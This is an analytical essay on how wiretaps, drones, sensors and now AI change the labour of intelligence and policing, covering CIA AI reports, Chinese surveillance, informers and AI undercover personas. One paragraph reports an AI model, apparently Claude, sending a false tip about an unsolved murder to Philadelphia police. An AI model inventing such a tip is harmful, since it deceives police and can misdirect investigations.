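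Even with more money, the FBI could not quickly hire enough linguists, because it had to be able to trust them. After its director made a public appeal in September 2001, more than 20,000 people applied within a month. Vetting eliminated over 90 per cent of the contract linguists whose applications the FBI processed, and those who passed waited about 13 months. Other intelligence agencies were competing for the same people. The FBI did save its linguists some time by having staff who spoke only English review the many recordings that turned out to be in English.

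Meanwhile the computers were running out of space and automatically deleting old recordings. At three of the eight offices the auditors tested, the system might have deleted al-Qaeda recordings before any linguist had heard them. The FBI kept archive copies, but these did not show whether anyone had reviewed them, so a linguist who retrieved a batch might have to listen to all of it again.

The backlog was probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Field offices compiled the figures by hand, and auditors from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General accepted that much of the unheard material might be worthless. The FBI's *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005) quotes their follow-up audit, which found that none of the counterterrorism backlog was in the highest-priority cases as of March 2005. But the same audit also found that linguists had not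 reviewed some high-priority recordings within the required 24 hours.

The problem remained in 2009. Another audit that year, summarised by the website Privacy SOS, found that the FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of 4.8 million hours of recordings. Nearly all of the unheard material came from espionage cases. The FBI also had fewer linguists than in 2005. The auditors counted about 47,000 unheard hours in counterterrorism cases, but according to NBC News' *FBI faces counterterror backlog*, the FBI put the figure at 4,770 and said the auditors had counted recordings twice when offices shared them.

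### The people behind an unmanned aircraft

Predators and Reapers are American drones that a crew on the ground flies by satellite link, often from thousands of miles away. The crew can use them to watch an area for many hours and, if ordered, to fire missiles at it. The US Air Force stopped calling them "unmanned" because people took the word to mean that the aircraft flew themselves (Mitchell Institute, 2017). It now prefers "remotely piloted aircraft".

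The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the staff needed to keep watch over one area for 24 hours. They add up to 212:

| Work | People |
|---|---:|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators, who control the cameras | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Video analysts | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Leadership | 39 |

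*Apples and Oranges*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a lower air force figure of about 170 people per patrol. The two counts may not include the same jobs, but in both, a patrol needs far more people than the two flying the aircraft at any moment.

A drone patrol needs many people largely because it lasts so long. An ordinary aircraft has to land when its pilot gets tired, but a drone can stay up while one pilot hands over to another, so each seat needs several people over a day. The patrol in the Guardian's list uses four aircraft, and mechanics have to maintain them all. A separate crew near the runway handles take-off and landing.

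The long patrol also produces video around the clock. Analysts have to watch it live to warn troops of an ambush or tell the pilot that a child has walked into view. An aircraft with more powerful sensors can need even more analysts. The air force told the magazine that one patrol by the Global Hawk, a large, high-altitude surveillance drone, took about 260 people, about 160 of them imagery analysts. An air force spokesman cautioned that the Global Hawk collects information on a different scale from the smaller drones.

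At one time the U.S. Air Force was flying 60 Predator and Reaper patrols a day, with staff from more than 30 specialities. Each patrol needed 170 to 212 people, or between 10,000 and 13,000 in total. The air force had too few crews. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2016) reports that in December 2015 it set out plans to double its drone pilots and sensor operators and buy 75 more Reapers, for which it wanted $3 billion over five years. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to ease the workload of its video analysts.

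Drones made it practical to watch many more places for much longer, and the air force used them to do so. They did not necessarily waste labour, since watching the same area continuously with soldiers or piloted aircraft might have taken more people and would have put them in danger.

### From the scene to the desk

The table below compares these technologies with the two earlier ones. "Eased" means people could do a task more quickly, more safely or from further away. "Left alone" means they had to do it much as before, and sometimes had more of it to do.

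| Technology | Interpreting intelligence | Local knowledge | Target judgement | Arrest | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Eased: resisting troops became more dangerous | Left alone |
| Air policing | Left alone | Eased: aircraft took officers to remote camps | Left alone | Eased: some wanted men surrendered | Left alone |
| Wiretap | Left alone, with far more material | Eased: calls showed who knew whom | Eased: calls gave evidence about individuals | Left alone | Eased slightly: microphones in interrogation rooms |
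| Sensor network | Eased: computers sorted and located signals | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
| Drone | Left alone, with far more material | Eased: crews could watch daily routines | Eased: crews had longer to look before a strike | Left alone | Left alone |

No technology completely took over any of the five tasks, partly because the list includes only tasks that earlier machines had left to people. Machines did take over other work, such as waiting beside a telephone line or lying hidden next to a road.

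Much of the remaining work moved from the scene to a desk. A man who might once have counted trucks from a ditch in Laos now read sensor signals in Thailand, and a drone pilot could go home after a shift. The move was never complete, because the Stasi kept its informants and drones needed mechanics at the airfield. But a growing share of the work was listening to recordings, watching video and writing reports. Language models can now do work of this kind when they translate and summarise. Arrests changed much less. A Reaper's crew could watch a house for a week, but somebody still had to go there and seize the man inside if the government wanted him alive.

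## Can AI interpret intelligence?

*AI and Expertise*, written for the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, divides intelligence work into sensing the world and making sense of it. Wiretaps, sensors and drones took over much of the sensing but left most of the sense-making to people.

Interpreting an intercepted call, such as the one about the wedding on Friday, takes four steps. Someone has to transcribe it and translate it if necessary, notice it among thousands of others, and connect the caller to what else the police know, such as a brother who prints leaflets. Then someone has to judge whether the caller means a strike, and how confident to be. AI already does much of the first two steps. It does the third well where the records are good, and the CIA has begun to try it on the fourth.

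### Transcribing and translating

Speech recognition software can transcribe a clear conversation in a widely spoken language nearly as well as a person can, and language models translate the text in seconds. Both make more mistakes when the line is noisy, when people talk over one another, and with dialects for which developers have few recordings. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, so a reader may take a joke for a threat. Intelligence agencies still want the technology. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in 2025, some for translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

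How much labour this saves depends on how much people still have to listen to. In an example where all the figures are illustrative, an agency records 10,000 hours of foreign speech a day. A linguist listens for six hours of each shift and needs 90 minutes for each hour of recording, because of replays and notes, so one linguist covers four hours of recordings a day. The same linguist can cover 12 hours a day by reading transcripts. Each linguist works 220 days a year, so the agency has to employ about 1.66 linguists for every one on duty every day of the year.

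| Arrangement | Hours of speech people cover each day | Linguists on duty | Linguists employed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linguists listen to everything | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4,150 |
| Software transcribes, linguists read everything | 10,000 | 830 | 1,380 |
| Software transcribes and selects, linguists listen to the selection | 595 | 150 | 250 |

Transcription alone cuts the staff by two-thirds. The cut is larger when software also picks out the recordings worth hearing. In the last row, it selects 5 per cent of the recordings, and linguists listen to those 500 hours plus a random 1 per cent of the rest. That sample would catch only about one in a hundred of the calls the software had wrongly passed over, but the agency could use it to estimate how many there were. If the agency then recorded 17 times as much, it would need as many linguists as it had at the start.

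Software also eases the shortage of vetted linguists that slowed the FBI. The software needs vetting too, but one approval covers every copy an agency runs. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said the agency used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. He wants it to complete most acquisitions within six months.

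### Finding the relevant item

Once speech has been transcribed, a computer can search it by keyword, and a language model can also search it by meaning, for example to find calls in which someone seems to be arranging a meeting without naming the place. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) listed the automated search for political dissent as a risk whose likelihood needed more study, and noted that sifting such data had once taken "millions of human analysts". Large Chinese platforms now routinely scan their users' posts with AI. In the United States, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help its analysts. Its cybersecurity chief expects jobs that take days or weeks to be done "much faster" with AI, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

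Video used to be harder to search, because nobody had described it in words. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times article based on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts, reports that local police forces are adding computer vision and language models to camera networks that date from the mid-2010s. The old networks could find a person automatically only if an officer supplied a picture. With the latest products from Hikvision, China's biggest video surveillance company, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. The new software also automatically alerts the police when a crowd gathers, a car drives erratically, or someone lingers by a bridge and may be about to jump.

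The upgrade is cheap compared with the original network, which analysts think cost the authorities about 300 billion yuan. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or about $760 a camera. The budgets in the 12 tenders Olcott reviewed ranged from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million per district. New cameras can cost three times as much as older models, and some local governments are already late in paying for the previous batch. Many therefore keep the old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the pictures.

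Most of what outsiders know about how well this works comes from people who sell it. A Hikvision executive told Olcott that police no longer have to review footage by hand, and industry executives said that police in Hangzhou, the company's home city, were saving a lot of time. Olcott doesn't report how many hours were saved or how often the alerts are right. In *China’s security state sells an AI dream*, Wang describes a Beijing hotel ballroom full of police officers from all over China, listening to executives explain how AI could perfect surveillance.

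Users outside China sound just as pleased. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes another Financial Times article, about tools that intelligence officers use. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, but the new ones let an officer search for one man handing a bag to another, or for a recently repainted vehicle. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," said a European official whose country uses them on its cities.

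Alerts are harder to get right than searches. An officer usually searches because something has happened, whereas alert software monitors everyone, and hardly anyone is doing what it is meant to detect. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would flag nearly all of the ten, but also about 10,000 people who are no threat. If an officer needs half an hour to look into each of those people, that is 5,000 hours of work.

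Better software may be more than 99 per cent accurate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. With one false alarm per 10,000 people, the system would flag only about 100 harmless residents, and a second model could check those alerts before an officer saw them. The police would still struggle to find out how many real threats the system missed, because they would have few known cases to test it on.

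### Linking items to a person

Police can learn much more from a phone number, a face on a camera and a train ticket when they know that all three belong to the same person. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes software that makes these connections. A cybersecurity researcher known as NetAskari found an unsecured test version of a police dashboard for Zhangjiakou, a city in Hebei province that hosted events at the 2022 Winter Olympics. It held real data, including the passport photos and private phone numbers of almost every foreign journalist in Beijing around 2021, NetAskari among them.

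The dashboard showed a visitor's train carriage and seat. It imported photos from the face-recognition gates at ski resorts, and logged petrol purchases and visits to places where people hand in petitions. It used camera footage to graph who had met whom and how much time they had spent together. When a journalist with a "trackable" tag entered the district, it could warn the police automatically. NetAskari told Zheng that the police no longer needed two or three cars to follow someone.

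A test version proves only that the developers could assemble these records, which is easy to do for a foreign visitor who buys tickets in his own name. The graphs also don't show why people met. Software could establish that the same men met behind a bakery on nine consecutive Thursdays, but not that they met to play cards. Similarly, Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm a suspect's identity, but think it is far less reliable at picking out "risky" people from millions whom the police have no particular reason to suspect.

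### The CIA's machine-written report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that nobody at the agency took part in writing it. Press accounts of the speech do not mention the report's subject, its readers or whether its conclusions were right, so the announcement shows that AI can produce a document in the form of an intelligence report, but not whether the report was any good.

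The CIA's report was probably not the first such product in American intelligence either. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures and maps, was already circulating material labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" in 2025. Its director, Frank Whitworth, says in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the label shows readers whether a machine analysed the image or only sent the product out. Deciding what an image contains is a narrower job than explaining what a foreign government intends, which may be why the CIA considered its own report a first.

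Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* also quotes Ellis as saying that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expects it to draft key judgements, edit, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review. Key judgements are the conclusions at the front of an intelligence report, so drafting them is a good part of the thinking. The analyst still accepts, changes or rejects the draft, and officers in the field still recruit human sources.

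Ellis said that within a decade the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and its officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. He presented this as a way to work faster and on a larger scale, and did not forecast a smaller staff. But an officer who supervises ten agents cannot examine each report as closely as an officer who wrote the report personally.

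Ellis promised that people would keep making the key decisions, and Ratcliffe said in June that "only people can decide which path to follow". Both officials were stating a policy rather than describing a technical limit, and both had good reason to reassure their staff. Another government could use the same software under a different policy.

The companies that make the software can object as well. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, declined to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Defense One, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled its products a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, and Anthropic went to court. Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it and was looking to use several suppliers. A company's refusal can therefore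 deprive the government of many AI analysts at once, but only until the government finds another supplier or builds its own model.

### Confident mistakes

A poor human analyst often writes a poor report, which puts the reader on guard, but a language model can write just as fluently when the evidence is thin. Given the call about the wedding, the brother with the leaflets and two other men who travelled that Friday, it can produce equally coherent accounts of a planned strike and of a wedding.

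An analyst who has to approve forty such drafts in a morning will probably accept most of them. If one report presents the strike as established, the next may cite it, and a guess then looks like a fact confirmed by two sources. Models may also give the most common reading of the evidence and leave out an unusual one that a stubborn colleague would have argued for. Junior analysts who spend their days approving drafts have fewer chances to learn to argue for such readings.

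Agencies can ask a model how sure it is. But to find out whether the judgements it rates 70 per cent likely prove right about 70 per cent of the time, they have to compare many of them with what happened, which in intelligence they often never learn. They can also have a second model argue the opposite case, though two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake. Whitworth wants a person to double-check the machine where an error would be dangerous, such as in warning of attacks. Human analysts make confident mistakes too, and without a published comparison on real intelligence it is hard to tell whether they make more than models do.

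### Distorted records in autocracies

Analysts who work for an autocracy also have to interpret people who have learned to hide what they think. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A model learns to recognise dissent by studying examples, and people produce fewer useful examples the more they fear the police.

Yang tested the idea in an experiment with data on Chinese censorship. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think and a government most needs to know it. More data did not easily solve the problem, although data from free countries helped.

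In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) argues that foreign data is of limited help, because users in China write in puns and code words that people abroad don't need. He reports that platforms still employ human reviewers to settle ambiguous cases. But he also describes censors reacting quickly in September 2025, after microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about the conversation surged on Chinese platforms before the censors suppressed them. A joke about immortality that one user sent on the messaging app WeChat vanished from his phone and never reached his colleague.

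Law takes some hope from the fact that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". This advantage may be shrinking. Yang's experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, and a current language model does not need thousands of examples of a new joke if its instructions explain the joke. It might even infer from the day's news why people are suddenly writing about the age of 150. Protesters could still gain a few hours by doing something new, as they did in November 2022 when they held up blank sheets of paper.

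Officials distort the records as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that local officials may suppress alerts if their superiors demand stability, or inflate them if their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate its accuracy. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. A model trained on those codes would have learned to classify the depositors as a health risk.

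The evidence for this second kind of distortion is weaker. *Spirals of Delusion*, by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argued that AI distorts dictators' decisions and makes dictators more dangerous. In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), one of the three concedes that the essay made "plausibility claims" and credits Yang with the harder work of testing a similar argument. Yang's test concerned what citizens hide, so the claim about officials rests mostly on cases like Henan.

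### Can sensors correct the record?

A government that distrusts its officials' reports can collect its own data. Police in Fujian province have patented a system meant to detect "potential mass incidents" early by comparing data from acoustic sensors and surveillance cameras with official reports, according to AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026). If a county reports a quiet week while microphones pick up chanting in its main square, provincial officials can question the report.

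This kind of comparison should work for events that leave physical traces, such as a crowd, a train journey or a factory that has stopped using electricity. But a patent is not evidence that the system works, and nobody seems to have measured how much false reporting such comparisons catch. Local officials often maintain the cameras, and can be slow to repair one whose footage makes them look bad. They may also have written the old reports from which a model learns to tell a protest from a festival.

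Sensors reveal much less about opinions. A man who hates the government looks the same in a bus queue as one who admires it. Intercepted calls reveal more, because people speak more freely to their families than in public, at least until they suspect someone is listening.

Rulers may also ignore accurate information. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a theoretical model in which repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then values loyalty over competence in subordinates and so makes more bad decisions. An AI analyst has no career to protect and might report bad news that a loyal subordinate would hold back. But officials with careers to protect choose its data and write its instructions, and they can change either if its reports displease the ruler.

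## Can AI replace local knowledge?

Local knowledge consists largely of facts about kinship, grudges and reputations, which help a good constable guess whether an informer is lying. Suppose the police have a file on a man they suspect of belonging to a banned union. It lists his address, job, relatives and the people he telephones. A neighbour could tell them that he has not spoken to his brother since their father's funeral, that he talks about strikes only when drunk, and that the woman who reported him owes him money.

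### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The best-known account of such knowledge is *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James C. Scott, who calls it by the Greek word *metis*. In a passage that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics reprints, he defines metis as "a wide array of practical skills and acquired intelligence" for responding to surroundings that keep changing. For example, a captain who has crossed an ocean still hands over the ship to a harbour pilot, who knows the local currents and sandbanks but would struggle to write all of that down in a manual.

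Scott contrasted metis with the simplified knowledge that governments collect. Officials imposed permanent surnames and standard measures, and mapped land, so that someone who had never visited a village could tax it. Such simplified knowledge can be enough for terrible coercion. In 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office made a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The occupiers were persecuting everyone in a registered group, so they did not need to know who had quarrelled with whom. A government needs much more local knowledge when it wants to punish people for what they have done in secret.

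AI weakens one part of Scott's argument. Metis is difficult to turn into rules, but a language model does not need rules, because it learns from examples much as an apprentice does. It may still lack examples from a particular town. If nobody wrote down why two brothers there fell out, no model can learn it from the files.

*Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes* (2005), by the anthropologist Tania Li, questions another part of Scott's account, his picture of an all-seeing state "up there" that gradually spreads into places beyond its reach. The constable who grew up in the town works for the government and also belongs to the place, as did the chiefs and clerks of colonial Sudan. Governments have long had local knowledge, but mostly in the heads of people like these.

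### Why people inform on their neighbours

Stathis Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) explains when governments and rebels can obtain local knowledge. His theory covers wars in which both sides compete for the same villages, and it starts from each side's need to stop residents from helping the other.

Indiscriminate violence is usually a poor way to do this, because it may drive residents to the other side for protection. It can work if the other side is too weak to protect anyone. In October 1941 German troops burned two villages in northern Greece and shot all 207 men there. Men from neighbouring villages then formed militias to keep the partisans out, and handed some partisans over to the Germans. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, an article by Kalyvas, argues that armies often use indiscriminate violence even where it backfires, because it takes far fewer resources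 than selective violence.

Selective violence requires information that is hard to get. Captured papers and photographs are difficult to interpret, and people under torture will say anything. Kalyvas concludes that the most effective source is denunciation, in which residents report each other. They have plenty of motives, from political conviction to a disputed field. The usual deterrent is fear that the victim's family will denounce them to the other side in return.

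Kalyvas puts this into a simple model, where *x* is the value a villager places on getting rid of a rival, *y* is the loss from being killed in revenge, and *q* is the probability of that revenge. If the rival does not denounce anyone first, the villager gains from denouncing when *x* is greater than *q* times *y*. In his example, *x* is 33 and *y* is 100, so the villager informs if the chance of retaliation is below 33 per cent.

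That chance depends mainly on who controls the village, because a side that is firmly in charge can protect the people who inform for it. Kalyvas therefore expects a different pattern of violence at each level of control:

| Who controls the village | Do residents denounce each other? | Expected violence |
|---|---|---|
| Government, fully | Seldom truthfully, since hardly anyone helps the rebels | Little; any rebel attacks are indiscriminate |
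| Government, mostly | Yes, to the government | Mainly selective, by the government |
| Both sides equally | No, for fear of retaliation | Little |
| Rebels, mostly | Yes, to the rebels | Mainly selective, by the rebels |
| Rebels, fully | Seldom truthfully, since hardly anyone helps the government | Little; any government attacks are indiscriminate |

The surprising prediction is for the middle case, where the two sides are equally strong. Many people there help each side, but nobody dares to name them.

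### How well the theory fits

Kalyvas tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, where he used interviews and court archives to reconstruct the 1940s civil war in every locality. In *Empirics II*, a later chapter of his book, he calls the results broadly supportive. Some villages had no killings even though the theory predicted them, possibly because neighbours who had spared each other once went on doing so. The theory also failed to predict some revenge killings.

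He and a colleague then used data the American military collected on Vietnamese hamlets. The communist Vietcong did most of their selective killing in hamlets they controlled largely but not fully, as the theory predicts. The Americans and their allies bombed and shelled most heavily where the Vietcong were in complete control.

Other researchers have found exceptions, which Kalyvas (2012) reviews in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*. Gonzalo Vargas found that right-wing paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, using information mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides. Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel used selective violence more in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which they attribute to Israel's much greater power. Rex Douglass argues that in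 Vietnam the threat of random attacks pushed civilians into giving information.

So a much stronger side can do without volunteers, but in these cases it still depended on defectors, prisoners and frightened civilians for information.

The Spanish Civil War is a more promising precedent for a government that wants to rely on records. Laia Balcells found that the first killings behind the front lines were more common in places where the left and right had won similar shares of the vote before the war. Kalyvas notes that information was much less scarce in Spain than in a guerrilla war because people had supported their parties openly. Social media could have a similar effect today, since a government that bans a movement can look up who praised it when that was still safe.

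### What phones, payments and cameras reveal

Digital traces are better than informers for some tasks. Phone locations show who was in the same building, payments show who supports whom, and family group chats reveal kinship. These records may cover a whole town for years, far more than an informer could remember. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, warns that AI could connect an apparently harmless trace to a spy's secret activity years later.

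Traces reveal much less about grudges. Two brothers who refuse to speak to each other leave the same call record as two strangers. If one complains about the other in messages that the police can read, a language model can find the quarrel and summarise it. How far traces can replace informers therefore depends on how much of their lives people conduct by phone. SCSP points out that leaders of authoritarian governments and terrorist groups avoid doing so, and that many sensitive discussions happen face to face.

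Union members could also leave their phones at home and meet in person. Doing this once would reveal little, although SCSP calls it counterproductive for spies because a phone that suddenly goes silent is itself a signal. If 30,000 people in the town own phones and 2 per cent leave them at home on any given evening, the police cannot question all 600 about a meeting of twenty. But if the same twenty phones stay at home on four Thursdays in a row, software could pick them out, along with the phones of other groups that meet on Thursdays, such as a swimming club.

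The members could adapt again by meeting at events they would attend anyway, such as weddings or football matches. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) gives a similar example from spying. Every day, scores of people in a city drop paper cups on the ground, and occasionally one of them is an intelligence officer leaving a message for a source. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, doubts that any surveillance system could tell the difference. But a security service that already suspects someone can inspect every cup that person drops.

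This suggests that traces are better for following a suspect than for finding one. An informer at the wedding can give the police a suspect's name, and they can then learn a great deal about that person from records. The Chinese authorities in Xinjiang sent officials into people's homes even though they had gathered exceptionally detailed data on residents.

A union whose members avoid surveillance by never telephoning each other takes longer to call a strike and finds it harder to recruit strangers. Police surveillance may therefore weaken the union even if the police never learn who belongs to it.

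### Is the informer lying?

People who denounce their neighbours often have something to gain. Kalyvas quotes a complaint made during the American occupation of Iraq that only one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. In 1941 the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, found so many people denouncing their spouses for private reasons that it made accusers state under oath whether they were planning a divorce.

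But people with grudges sometimes report the truth. During the Second World War, German forces burned the Norwegian village of Telavaag after a woman told them, correctly, that British agents were passing through it. She was angry because she had not received her share of the coffee the agents brought. A system that ignored everyone with a grudge would have missed the agents.

Kalyvas thinks the best remedy is probably to cross-check denunciations and punish false ones. Armies in civil wars rarely did this well, because it takes firm control and an efficient bureaucracy. AI could make the checking much easier. If a woman says that her cousin hosted a meeting on Tuesday, software can check whether the cousin's phone was in another city, whether any known members were nearby, and whether she and the cousin are in court over an inheritance. In a town with good records, it might catch more lies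 than the constable does. It would have less evidence to check if she reported a remark made over dinner.

Mulligan also hopes that AI can detect lies from people's faces. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch a false rumour if the informer who repeated it believed it.

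AI also helps informers make up reports. Mulligan writes that until recently, few informers had the skill to invent a source's whole career, and forging photographs or documents to support it usually took an intelligence agency. Now a paid informer with nothing to report can give a language model his colleagues' names and his own past reports, and ask for something plausible. Mulligan thinks this may already be happening but gives no confirmed case.

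An AI model has sent the police a false tip without posing as a regular informer. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that a model made by Anthropic pretended to know something about an unsolved murder. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) identifies the model as Claude and reports that a spam filter stopped the message before any detective read it. A filter may not stop thousands of more convincing tips. Police could insist on meeting each informant in person, but that would take officers' time and scare off people who wanted to stay anonymous.

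A government may be able to frighten people even if it is often wrong about whom it punishes. In 1921 British intelligence concluded that all but one of the people the Irish Republican Army had killed as informers had told the British nothing. It also judged that the killings were highly effective in deterring others. Kalyvas explains that selective violence deters people as long as they believe that those using it choose their victims with reasonable care.

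Cameras and rumours about AI might create that belief without much local knowledge. But Kalyvas thinks the belief depends on local agents, partly because they prevent obvious mistakes. If the police arrested a man whom the whole town knew to be the government's most loyal supporter, residents would start to doubt the system's information.

### Can AI recruit and run informers?

A case officer, who recruits intelligence sources, can cultivate only a few people at a time. SCSP argues that AI could hold early conversations with hundreds at once. The AI would search online for people with useful access and a grievance, approach them under false identities and keep up friendly small talk for months. Once someone seemed willing, a human case officer would take over and make the final decision to recruit.

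The SCSP paper draws on workshops and research rather than a trial, and it is inconsistent about what AI can do. It first says that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country, but later describes AI doing much of that.

Criminals have already shown that conversation on this scale is practical. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports Anthropic's finding that more than 4,700 AI personas on fake dating apps had interacted with 25,000 people. Getting a lonely person to keep chatting is easier than getting a union member to betray his friends, but some of the techniques are probably the same.

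Mulligan expects human intelligence, meaning information from human sources, to become more important. He argues that as AI makes satellite pictures and intercepted calls cheap for everyone, a well-placed source will offer an advantage rivals cannot easily copy. A government could hide its real calls among ten times as many fake ones, and a source inside it might know which were real. He says in Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* that this work will need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future.

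Mulligan and SCSP disagree less than this suggests. He accepts that AI models already rival people at persuasion in some limited settings. He wants AI to coach case officers before meetings, and suggests it could conduct first interviews with strangers who offer information. SCSP wants to keep human officers and have AI assist them.

Mulligan's argument is also stronger for human sources than for human case officers. Someone who sits in on a minister's meetings can report what the minister intends, whether a person or a machine asks the questions. The case for human officers depends more on trust. Mulligan expects convincing fakes to make people wary of anything they receive electronically, which would favour meeting in person. SCSP adds that people who risk their lives may need human contact, and may feel betrayed if they learn they have been confiding in a machine.

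Police informers often want something practical, such as a dropped charge or protection from the people they betray. A government could authorise software to drop the charge. Protection is harder to provide remotely, because in Kalyvas's model people inform when someone nearby can keep them safe. An app might help by letting them report a neighbour without being seen at the police station, but in a small place people can often guess who talked. In one Greek village, the Germans brought a hooded informer to identify resistance members, and so many residents recognised him that he had to take the hood off.

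### Police and false online personas

Some American police departments have bought AI that talks to suspects. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* (2025) found that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a Massive Blue product. Its personas can chat with suspected traffickers by text message and on social media, and the company also offered them for use on "college protesters". As of summer 2024, Overwatch had not led to any known arrests.

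Later results are hard to find. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* notes that the company and its police customers have been secretive about how Overwatch works. There is evidently some demand for such personas, since Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reports that a company was still offering them to departments across the country in August 2026.

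In other cases, AI only disguises a human officer. Bot Mutiny's summary of one case, *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), describes an officer setting up an account with an AI-generated photograph and messaging a man for days. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child to Lure Out a Suspected Predator* (Cole, 2026) reports the arrest of the man, who had tried to meet what the article's summary calls an "AI persona". Police in Connecticut similarly use AI to make undercover officers look younger online (*Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*, 2026).

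If AI personas become good at handling informers, a police force could run many informers with far fewer officers. The Stasi, for example, needed officers to recruit its informers, meet them and write up what they said. But informers are enforcers too, so an AI that managed all of them would still rely on people who could invent a report, warn a friend or stop answering.

A person can refuse to inform for the police only if he knows that he is informing. A union member might confide in an online friend without knowing that the friend is police software. He will probably tell it less than he would tell someone he has known since school, and even less once he has heard that such software exists.

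## Can AI judge who is a target?

Suppose software has searched the town's telephone and bank records and estimates a 70 per cent chance that a bookkeeper is the union's treasurer. The police still have to decide what to do about him. They might think 70 per cent is enough to open his post, barely enough to arrest him and far too little to shoot him.

The 70 per cent is a prediction, which here means filling in missing information, not necessarily about the future, from the information at hand. Choosing what to do about the bookkeeper takes judgement, because someone has to decide how much the government would gain by seizing the real treasurer and how much harm it would accept if the man turned out to keep a football club's books. Deciding who is a target therefore takes both prediction and judgement. AI can predict well where it has good data, so people disagree mainly about whether it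 can judge.

### Why cheap prediction might need more people

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make the best-known case that AI cannot judge who is a target. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easy, but an army that can make far more predictions needs more data to base them on and more judgement about how to use them.

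They see this as an old pattern. Engines and guns took over much of the moving and shooting, and computers took over collecting and passing on information, but each left people with more work on other tasks. Igloo White's sensors fit this pattern, since they kept some 400 people in Thailand busy.

Goldfarb and Lindsay do not claim that AI is equally weak at everything. They sort tasks by how much data there is and how hard it is to settle what one wants:

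| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines do better, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon fires on the wrong people |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

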